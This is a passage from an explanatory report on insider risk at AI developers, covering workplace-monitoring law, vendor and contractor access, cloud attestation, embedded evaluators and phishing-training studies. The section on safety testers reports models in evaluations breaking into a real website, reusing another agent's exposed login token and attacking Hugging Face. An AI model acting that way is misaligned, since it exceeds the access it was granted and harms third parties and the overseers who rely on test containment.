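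American employers can monitor work accounts and devices extensively, especially if they tell staff first. The federal Wiretap Act, which prosecutors used to charge Alfozan, also limits employers. It generally forbids intercepting conversations and electronic messages as they happen. Interception is usually legal under the act if one participant consents, so many companies ask new employees to accept monitoring in writing. The act generally doesn't cover video without sound.

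The Stored Communications Act protects messages held by an email or messaging service. It lets the company that provides the service access them, so an employer can usually read messages on its own system. But the employer can't use a saved password to open someone's personal account. In 2008 a federal judge in New York found that a fitness company had broken the law by opening a former employee's Hotmail account this way.

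Technology companies sometimes also provide their employees' personal accounts. In 2012 Microsoft read a blogger's Hotmail to find an employee who had leaked its software. After criticism, it promised in 2014 to refer such cases to the police instead. AI developers should adopt the same rule for their employees' private chatbot conversations.

California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, so an employee's agreement to monitoring doesn't cover a supplier or friend on the same call. The state also protects privacy at work more broadly, although its supreme court ruled in 2009 that an employer was not liable for hiding a camera in an office to catch an after-hours intruder. The employer had a specific suspicion and limited the camera's location and hours. Similar limits would be sensible for a developer that suspects someone of bugging a room.

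Since 2023 the California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger companies. An employer must tell employees what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep the data. It may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, but the employer can keep what it needs for security.

New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring, and the employees have to acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice, but Connecticut makes an exception when an employer reasonably suspects wrongdoing and monitoring may produce evidence of it.

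Labor law limits what a company may look for. The National Labor Relations Act protects most employees, with or without a union, when they discuss pay and working conditions with one another. Managers generally lack this protection. An employer may not spy on such discussions or make staff think it is doing so. Searching everyone's uploads for model weights is normally lawful, but flagging chat messages that contain "union" or "salary" risks a complaint.

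### California's rules on automated firing

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on September 30, 2026 that forbids employers to fire or discipline anyone solely because of an automated system's output. He had vetoed a broader version a year earlier, calling it "overly broad", as Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reported. The new law takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that primarily relies on such a system must:

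1. Have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as witness interviews.
2. Disregard the result if the person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.
3. Tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and whom to contact.
4. Describe the employee's own data that the system used, if the employee asks.

The state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can seek damages in court. The penalty is $500 per violation. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist a human decision, so it probably covers an insider-risk score that leads to a dismissal. Firewalls and tools that manage logins and access are exempt. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that lawsuits will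 test the term. The law also doesn't specify whether suspending someone's access during an investigation counts as discipline, so a short suspension on full pay is the safer choice.

An exemption covers systems that an employer needs in order to comply with certain federal defense and national security requirements. It applies only to operations subject to those requirements, so a developer with one military contract could not use it for its whole staff.

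A second California law restricts searching employees' messages for resentment, a popular idea in insider-threat research. From January 1, 2027, employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer someone's emotional state, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The law has a safety exception, but the scope of that exception is uncertain. Flynt's simulation includes a disgruntled employee whose chat messages become passive-aggressive. A tool that looked for this change in tone at a real California company could be illegal. It would also miss the simulation's malicious insider, who deliberately keeps a neutral tone.

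### What European law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a legal basis for using personal data in monitoring, even if they have told employees about it. As with background checks, an employee's consent is rarely enough, so employers usually argue that they have a legitimate interest in security. They must then show that the monitoring is necessary and that its benefits justify the intrusion. If blocking uploads to private cloud accounts would solve the problem, recording everyone's screen is hard to defend. Employers generally have to assess the risks in writing before they start systematic monitoring. The GDPR also restricts decisions that seriously affect a person if no human has meaningfully reviewed them.

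The leading case on reading messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account for answering customers. In 2007 it monitored the account for about a week, confronted him with 45 pages of messages, some of them intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and fired him for personal use. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. It said national courts should ask:

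- whether the employer gave clear notice beforehand;
- how much it monitored, and whether it read the content or only recorded that messages were sent;
- whether it had a good enough reason, especially for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result;
- whether there were safeguards against abuse.

The employer had banned personal use, but the ban included no warning that someone might read Bărbulescu's messages. The court also has jurisdiction over the UK, so the ruling matters in London as well as Paris.

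Secret monitoring is sometimes allowed. In 2019 the same court accepted hidden cameras at a Spanish supermarket that had lost large amounts of stock. The manager had good reason to suspect serious theft, and the cameras ran for only ten days in a public part of the shop.

In some countries a company also has to involve its works council, a body elected by employees. A German employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behavior or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. French employers have to consult staff representatives but don't need their approval. A developer installing the same monitoring software in every office can therefore expect the process to take longer in Germany.

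European regulators have fined employers for how they monitored staff. In December 2024 France's data protection authority fined a real estate company €40,000 for constantly filming staff and using software that measured pauses in computer use and took regular screenshots. In 2020 the Hamburg authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service center in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes. The practice came to light after a configuration error made them visible across the company for several hours. An insider-risk file could contain similar details and leak in the same way.

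### What monitoring does to staff

A 2022 analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar combined results from 70 groups of workers. Electronic monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01). It was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), more stress (0.11) and more harmful behavior at work (0.09). These correlations are weak, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and they may partly reflect employers monitoring people more when they already have problems with them.

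An experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues gives stronger evidence that monitoring can cause rule-breaking. They gave about 200 American workers tasks they could cheat on and told half that they were under surveillance. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers think that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their conduct, and found that the effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly. But cheating in a study is much less serious than stealing a model.

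Monitoring can also reduce theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Theft that the software could identify fell by 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent, mostly because existing staff changed their behavior. The software flagged specific kinds of dishonest transaction, and the thefts were small and frequent. An AI developer faces rarer and far larger thefts, so it should not expect the same percentages.

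The effect on turnover is harder to establish, partly because studies often ask people whether they intend to leave without checking whether they do. Researchers at AI companies have unusually good job options elsewhere, and in California a non-compete agreement can't stop them from joining a competitor, so a company that monitors keystrokes may lose its most employable people first. Staff who feel constantly suspected may also be less willing to report a strange phone call or admit that they sent a file to the wrong address.

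### A system that is lawful and useful

A developer should focus its monitoring on model weights, sensitive code and unpublished research, and log every transfer out of the systems that store them. It doesn't need to record keystrokes, take constant screenshots or read everyone's private messages. This narrower monitoring produces fewer false alarms and is easier to justify under the GDPR.

The company should give staff a short written notice of what it records, who can see the records and how long it keeps them. The notice can leave out the exact alert thresholds. Retention periods should depend on the type of record. Google needed logs more than a year and a half old to reconstruct Ding's uploads, so deleting transfer records after 90 days would be a mistake. Keeping the text of ordinary messages is more intrusive and less useful, so the company should delete it much sooner unless investigators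 need it.

Software can block a data transfer automatically, but a person should review the evidence before anyone questions, disciplines or dismisses an employee. The analysts who monitor employees are also insiders, and their tools let them look up colleagues, former partners or critics. The company should require a stated reason and a second person's approval for any search on a named person, and someone outside the security team should check the log of those searches.

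The company should keep monitoring data out of performance reviews. A manager who learns that an engineer logs in at eleven will be tempted to use it, and staff will then see the security system as a way to track their hours. Written rules can forbid this, but giving managers no access to the data is safer. The security team can test the system each month by sending harmless marked files to a private account and counting how many the system catches. The team should drop any rule that keeps flagging innocent people and never catches a test file or a real breach.

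## What risk comes from contractors, vendors, cloud staff and outside testers?

An AI developer can monitor its own laptops and accounts, but many of the people with inside access work for other companies. Those companies hire them, decide when they leave, and may hold the only records of what they do.

### Who has access without being on the payroll

Contracts vary, but the table shows a common arrangement for each group.

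| Outsider | Usual access | Who vets the person | Who sees the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labelers | Instructions, prompts and model answers; sometimes unreleased models | The labeling firm | The labeling firm; the developer sees use of its own models |
| Staff from an agency | Much the same as an employee in that job | The agency, sometimes with extra checks by the developer | The developer |
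| Cloud and data-center operators | The machines that store and run the model | The cloud company | Mostly the cloud company |
| Software vendors | Whatever the developer's staff put into the product, and any accounts connected to it | The vendor | The vendor, which may share some logs |
| External evaluators | Unreleased models; sometimes training records and internal documents | The evaluator | The developer, if they work on its systems |
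| Early-access customers | Use of a model before release; occasionally a full copy | The customer | The developer, unless the customer has a copy |
| Cleaners and guards | Rooms, desks and equipment | Their employer or the landlord | Whoever runs the building's doors and cameras |

Hiring through a staffing agency can make a company feel safer than it is. Some companies discovered this when agencies sent them North Korean workers with stolen identities. Cleaners and guards may have no login, but they are often alone in a room at night for long enough to photograph a whiteboard or hide a recorder. A company can cheaply prevent much of this by locking its most sensitive rooms and having them cleaned during the day with an employee present.

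The risk also grows with the size of the group. If each person again has a 0.1 percent chance of being corrupt, a team of six evaluators has a 0.6 percent chance of including at least one corrupt person, while a pool of 3,000 labelers has a 95 percent chance. A developer should assume that someone in a large labeling workforce will leak, and give labelers only material whose leak it could tolerate.

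### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would offer a limited number of companies Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. A few people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, so had permission to use some models and the software for testing them. The group belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. According to a Bloomberg passage reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. The group learned that format from a data breach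 at Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to several AI developers.

The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its report on April 21, so the access lasted at least two weeks. Its members reportedly built simple websites and avoided prompts about cybersecurity so that Anthropic would not notice them. They also claimed to have access to many other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

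Bloomberg saw documents, but its human source appears to have been the contractor, who had an obvious reason to describe the group as harmless. None of the accounts reports that anyone copied the model's weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how developers should protect their internal models, calls the incident a reported breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than Anthropic's statement. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that China must already have breached the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He offered no evidence except that a Discord group had done so.

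If the report of the method is accurate, Anthropic relied too much on outsiders not knowing where to look. A system that checked whether the contractor was assigned to the model would have blocked the request even if someone had guessed where to look. Monitoring for dangerous prompts would not have exposed people who were building websites, but checking the accounts using Mythos against a list of approved users might have.

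*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at about RAND's SL3, a security level meant to stop insiders. That may be true of how they protect weights, but this contractor's access suggests that their vendors' accounts were less secure.

Lindner's point about numbers is more convincing than his point about China. He estimated that thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies in the program could probably use Mythos, and he thought this made a leak almost inevitable. By late May the program had grown to about 200 organizations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Anthropic could at least cut off a customer that misused the service, but Mistral could not cut off access to its model after an employee of an early-access customer leaked a copy.

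### Labeling firms and other suppliers

Labelers write sample answers and grade a model's responses. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 partly on data from labeling services and paid contractors, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A competitor who sees the labelers' instructions can learn what a developer is trying to improve and how it defines a good answer.

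The Mercor breach began when a hacking group compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and a second group, Lapsus$, used this to break into Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about Mercor's recruits. Mercor also handles material from AI companies, and Meta paused its contracts with the firm. A flaw in LiteLLM also helped strangers find one of Anthropic's models, though Anthropic may have had no dealings with LiteLLM through Mercor.

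A labeling firm can also expose secrets without anyone stealing them. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which then worked for Google, Meta and xAI, kept project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and some listed contractors' private email addresses. Scale then disabled public sharing. The same month, Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale, making it the largest outside investor in a supplier that knew about its competitors' projects.

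A developer can limit these losses by having labelers work in its own web tool instead of sending files to the firm, and by removing product names from the instructions. It can also divide a sensitive project among several firms so that no firm learns the whole method. Giving unreleased models random names would make them harder to find, but the developer would still need to check permissions.

Ordinary business software creates a similar problem. The security startup Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic in October 2026 through a weakness in an outside company's business software, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report. Cathedral used an AI agent and found a way in within 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Cathedral reached meeting notes, Slack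 messages, and details of pay and job offers. Anthropic said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached source code or weights.

A foreign intelligence service could use pay records to identify staff who earn less than their colleagues or have been trying to negotiate a raise.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

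Criminals have already bribed a technology company's outsourced workers. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told US securities regulators that someone had paid several contractors or employees in overseas support jobs to copy customer information. The thieves wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the thieves' arrest.

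The theft affected 69,461 people and exposed names, addresses, images of identity documents and the last four digits of Social Security numbers. Coinbase expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on repayments and repairs. It said the support staff could not access customers' passwords or funds.

Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of these workers in the preceding months, and the company had dismissed them. But it realized the cases were part of one campaign only after the thieves' email arrived on May 11. Reuters later reported that one of the workers, an employee of the outsourcing company TaskUs in India, had been photographing her work screen with her phone. If a developer finds two contractors at the same vendor looking up unusual records, it should check whether the same person approached both.

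A support agent at an AI developer should have no way to reach the model weights, so bribing one would mainly endanger customers' conversations and personal details. A bribed labeler could sell unreleased instructions. A bribe that would be trivial to an engineer in San Francisco may equal months of pay for someone at an outsourcing center abroad, but that worker will usually have much less to sell.

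### What a cloud company's administrators can reach

Many AI developers rent computers from cloud companies, whose administrators maintain the machines and the software that divides them among customers. Those administrators may be able to copy a model's weights from memory while the model runs, and a technician in the data center may be able to remove a drive or attach a device.

The developer rarely knows who these people are. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but some escorts lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft then said it would stop using engineers in China for that work. The Pentagon was surprised by its supplier's staffing, and an AI company probably could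 be too.

Cloud companies offer some protections against misuse of access by their own staff. Amazon says that none of its staff can log in to its Nitro servers or read customer data in memory. It hired the security firm NCC Group to review that claim in 2023, and the firm found no gaps in the design. Google can give customers logs of its staff's access to their data, and Microsoft can ask for a customer's approval before its staff get access. These features help, but the customer still has to trust the company that produces the log.

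A developer can go further by holding its own encryption keys and requiring hardware attestation, which lets a chip prove what software it is running. The process has three steps:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved version.
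3. If they match, the server sends the key that unlocks the weights, in a form that only the protected part of that chip can read.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Access that the cloud company might otherwise allow as routine; it also gives the developer grounds to sue | Theft by a dishonest administrator |
| Customer-held keys | Reading stored weights without the developer's key | Copying weights from ordinary memory after the developer has released the key |
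| Attestation with confidential computing | Running the model on altered software; reading protected memory | Theft through flaws in the approved code or the chip; some physical attacks |

Physical attacks are a serious limitation of these hardware protections. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel processors and showed that forged attestation could also undermine protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and administrator privileges on it, which a dishonest data-center employee might have. The chipmakers consider such attacks outside the scope of their designs.

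Attestation protects much better against a remote administrator than against a technician beside the server. Until the hardware improves, developers also need locked cages, cameras, and two people present for repairs. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all priorities, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth.

### Why safety testers need deep access

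Restricting access is a harder choice with evaluators, because it can defeat the purpose of hiring them. In 2025 OpenAI gave outside assessors early and near-final versions of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even this kind of testing can miss the worst dangers if it happens shortly before release. A model may do harm while the developer is using it internally, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending the model questions.

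Apollo performs evaluations, so it benefits from demand for them. But its argument fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. Someone who examined only the finished product could not have prevented the attack.

The security objection to outside testing dates back to at least 2023, when Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* said that auditors must be able to protect valuable intellectual property because its theft could threaten national security. Each evaluator adds computers that someone has to secure and people who learn secrets.

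Two failures in July 2026 show how an evaluator's systems can add risk, although the models rather than the testers took the harmful actions. OpenAI (2026) reported that the testing company Irregular had told models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. One model then broke into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. In a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model reused a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed. An evaluator that tests several companies' models has to contain them and also separate them from each other.

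The institute detected the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until August 3. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes similar failures involving an outside testing environment. Anthropic found these failures only when it reviewed old transcripts.

### Bringing the testers inside

Testing on the developer's premises removes the need to send a model or sensitive records to another organization. The evaluator uses a company laptop, the developer's usual controls apply, and all access can end on the evaluator's last day. The test itself can still be unsafe, as when OpenAI's own environment failed in the Hugging Face attack.

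Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in this way in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organizations on November 16. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, to OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo.

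| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six, with company hardware and office space | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No access to Slack; limits on whom they may talk to |
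| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, and none of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He is right that this is not employee-level access, but OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful with Slack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a report that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. However, an evaluator might also learn from Slack how managers responded to a warning.

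A better compromise would let evaluators search Slack on a company laptop for a stated investigation, with their searches logged and their access set to expire. Managers who could read the log would see which mistakes an evaluator is about to uncover and which employees have been talking, so a small security team that does not report to the managers under review should hold it. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

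The choice of evaluator matters for both security and independence. METR will work inside two competitors, so it should use separate teams to avoid carrying one company's methods to the other by accident. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should do this work.

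Six carefully chosen outside testers on company laptops add little to the risk from a developer's own workforce, and they may find dangers that employees have missed or been reluctant to report, so the developer has good reason to accept them. Giving hundreds of testers broad access, or letting any of them take away copies of the weights, is harder to justify.

### What the contract should require

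A contract cannot physically stop a theft, but it can give the developer the information and authority it needs to limit one. It should require the following:

1. The supplier's workers pass the same checks as employees with the same access, and the developer can see proof. If local law forbids a check, the developer should reduce the person's access.
2. Each account belongs to one named person, and the supplier cannot replace that person or bring in a subcontractor without approval.
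3. Access covers a particular task and expires automatically unless someone at the developer renews it.
4. The supplier reports a departure or a change of job the same day, and before telling the worker if it is dismissing them.
5. The developer can inspect logs, test security and interview the supplier's staff, including after the contract ends.
6. The supplier reports a suspected breach within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know what happened.
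7. The supplier gives notice before a competitor buys a stake in it, and returns or deletes the developer's material when the work ends.

It is easy to neglect notice of vendor workers' departures because the developer may never have met the person who left. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 workers with accounts at the developer and 400 of them leave each year. If the vendor reports each departure a week late, about eight former workers will still have live accounts at any given time. Same-day notice reduces that to about one. Setting accounts to expire automatically limits the damage when the vendor forgets to report a departure.

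Evaluators need different audit terms. The developer should be able to check how evaluators protect its secrets, but not read their draft findings or the names of employees who spoke to them in confidence.

A large AI developer can probably impose these terms on a labeling firm that depends on its business. It has less power over a major cloud company, which is unlikely to let each customer interview its technicians. With a cloud company, the developer may have to accept an independent auditor's report and rely more on its own keys and attestation. Suppliers also usually limit how much they will pay after a breach, often to an amount based on the contract price. A firm earning $5 million a year could not compensate a developer for a stolen model that cost hundreds of millions to train, so the developer should decide what to share before it negotiates damages.

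## What does an insider-risk program do, and does staff training work?

Vetting, access limits, logs and supplier contracts produce information about people, which different departments usually hold. An insider-risk program brings that information together and makes someone responsible for acting on it. The CIA did not do this with Aldrich Ames, although different people knew about his drinking, his spending and his unreported meetings.

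The most detailed public guidance comes from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable, and on watching programs operate. The advice is not based on trials that compare companies with and without a program.

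### The parts of a program

A program needs one accountable owner. Gardner and colleagues observed that programs work best when the owner reports to the chief executive or a deputy. Programs under human resources tended to focus on managing people, while those under IT tended to focus on tools and data. At an AI developer, the owner should also be able to take concerns directly to the board, because the chief executive could be the person under suspicion.

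The program's owner works with a group from several departments. CISA's revised guide recommends including physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy staff, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes CISA's earlier advice on building such a team, published in January 2026. Most members don't need to see individual cases. They can supply records to a small core team that analyzes them. A startup may need only a part-time coordinator, provided everyone knows whom to call.

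The group then lists the company's critical assets, who has access to each one and whom to contact in an emergency. CISA's guide warns that insiders could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, so the list should include assets that insiders could tamper with as well as those they could steal.

Staff need a confidential way to report concerns, and the company needs a written threshold for opening an inquiry. The threshold might be either a specific suspicious act, such as an unexplained upload, or two independent warning signs about someone who can reach a critical asset. An employee's nationality or opinions about AI should not count toward it. Gardner and colleagues suggest that human resources keep a watch list based on signs such as repeated policy violations, poor performance and financial trouble. Many honest employees also show these signs, so every entry should have a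 reason and an expiry date.

Fairness rules protect the person under suspicion. Gardner and colleagues point out that nobody can fully retract an allegation, since people will remember it even if the inquiry clears the employee. Only those who need to know should hear about a case, a lawyer should approve each step, and the employee should have a chance to respond before anyone decides on discipline. Someone outside the program should check its work, in case a member uses the program to hide their own wrongdoing.

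Finally, the program records each decision, along with the evidence and reasons for it. Past cases can expose bad rules. For example, the CERT guide recommends examining an employee's activity in the 30 days before and after they resign. This check would have missed Linwei Ding's main uploads from Google, which he finished months before he resigned.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher is worried about Daniel, a colleague who helps train a new model. Since the company canceled his project, he has snapped at people and started coming in late at night. At lunch he said the company "deserves whatever happens to it".

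She calls the reporting line. The coordinator asks what she saw and heard, not what she thinks it means, and tells her not to investigate Daniel herself. Daniel can change the training code, which is a critical asset, and she has reported both a possible threat and a change in his habits. That meets the company's threshold for a limited inquiry.

Only the coordinator, a lawyer and one person from human resources discuss the case. They ask an analyst to check recent code changes and file transfers. The analyst requests logs for two whole teams so that the request doesn't reveal who is under suspicion, as Gardner and colleagues recommend. Coworkers had reviewed all of Daniel's code changes, and he had not moved any sensitive files.

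The group asks Daniel's manager to talk to him. The manager says people are worried about him and mentions the remark at lunch. Daniel explains that his mother is seriously ill in Australia and that he calls the hospital from the office at night to avoid waking his children. He is still angry about the project but embarrassed by what he said. The manager offers him paid leave, counseling and a choice of projects when he returns. While he is away, a colleague takes over his work and his access to the training code pauses, as it would for anyone on leave.

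The coordinator records the decision, deletes the logs that are no longer needed for the case and sets a date to check that Daniel received the help. She also tells the researcher that someone has followed up, without revealing anything about Daniel's family. If the logs had shown unexplained copying, the group would have suspended Daniel's access before anyone spoke to him.

### Why colleagues stay silent

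Some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues in the Air National Guard held back information because they feared security officials would overreact. Other people may not see why a colleague's problem concerns security. In the early 2000s, the Defense Department's research center PERSEREC found that supervisors and co-workers were willing to report clear security breaches but reluctant to report personal problems such as drinking.

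Gardner and colleagues warn that if employees think an insider-risk program exists to catch them, they may hide their behavior or stop reporting their co-workers. CISA's *Insider Threat 101 Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes a government expert as saying, "Everybody is the insider threat team". That could encourage people to speak up, but it could also sound like an order to spy on colleagues.

Few experiments have tested how to get staff to report concerns about colleagues. The known failures suggest giving staff a short list of specific things to report, such as someone asking to borrow a login, and explaining what happens after a report. A company could also publish anonymous yearly totals. If 30 of 40 reports led to support or no action and one led to dismissal, a worried colleague would have less reason to fear that a report would end someone's career. Complaints about the company's conduct should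 go to a separate channel, so that the insider-risk team doesn't investigate whistleblowers.

### Does a supportive employer have fewer insiders?

Carnegie Mellon researchers use the term "positive deterrence" for the idea that employees are less likely to harm an employer that treats them well. They surveyed members of an information-sharing group for people who run insider-risk programs and received 23 responses. The survey had 36 questions about how supported employees felt by their organization and 22 about how often insiders misused its computers.

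Organizations rated one point higher on support were rated about one point lower (slope −1.04) on the frequency of misbehavior, which was scored from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time"). The result was statistically significant, but there were only 23 responses. They came from people in the insider-risk field, who may not know how other employees feel. A respondent who likes their employer might also rate it as both supportive and well behaved. Even if the relationship is real, frequent misbehavior may make managers less supportive, rather than the other way around.

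The researchers also rated three past incidents and found that perceived support was negative in all three, job engagement in two, and relations with co-workers in one. But they had chosen incidents involving disgruntled insiders, who are likely to feel unsupported almost by definition. Gardner and colleagues accept that three cases can't support a general conclusion.

The recommendations are still sensible, because fair rewards, respectful managers and counseling are worth having anyway. They may prevent some thefts by resentful employees but would probably do little to stop someone like Theodore Hall, who acted from belief, or someone whose family a foreign government is threatening.

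### What OpenAI teaches its staff

Most of OpenAI's known training against social engineering concerns ordinary life outside the office. Staff hear about a stranger at a playground, people who offer money and people who eavesdrop in cafes, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. To illustrate seduction, OpenAI tells a story about a US diplomat in Russia in which spies sent a blond woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a redheaded woman, then a young man.

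The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transit, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. Anthropic and Google have similarly warned employees about outsiders seeking information.

The practical instructions are probably more useful than the spy stories. Erasing a whiteboard protects a secret even if nobody suspects the cleaner, while the story about a parent approached at a playground helps only if the parent recognizes the approach during a friendly conversation. The story could also make employees suspicious of harmless strangers. It would be better to teach employees to decide in advance what they can say about their work and to report anyone who keeps asking for more. There seems to be no published trial of whether such training works.

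### What phishing experiments found

Researchers have tested training against phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, which saw only an error message after clicking. The researchers compared how often each group fell for ten different phishing emails.

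Training reduced the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, compared with about 31 percent for one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently completed their annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

Suppose an attacker writes to 20 engineers and each has a 10 percent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 percent, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82 percent.

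The effect was small partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 10 percent of staff clicked a phishing link in the first month of the trial and more than half had clicked at least once by the eighth. The second figure is a running total, so it doesn't show that staff got worse, though the article gives that impression. If everyone had a steady 10 percent chance of clicking each month, about 57 percent would have clicked at least once after eight months.

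Other studies are no more encouraging. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. The title overstates the evidence, because the control group had only 462 people. With a click rate of about 10 percent, chance alone could change that group's result by nearly three points in either direction, enough to hide an effect as small as the one in San Diego. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees found that training made people more likely to click. According to Ho and colleagues, a later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists.

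Training pages may be more useful for teaching people to report suspicious emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university staff. After clicking on one fake email and seeing the training page, people were slightly more likely to click on the next, but this increase was largely absent when the page explicitly asked them to report suspicious messages. The study was not a randomized trial, so the pages may not have caused the difference. Still, one quick report can let the security team block the message for everyone. In 36 to 55 percent of Rozema and Davis's comparisons, someone reported the email before anyone clicked.

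### Why login keys work better

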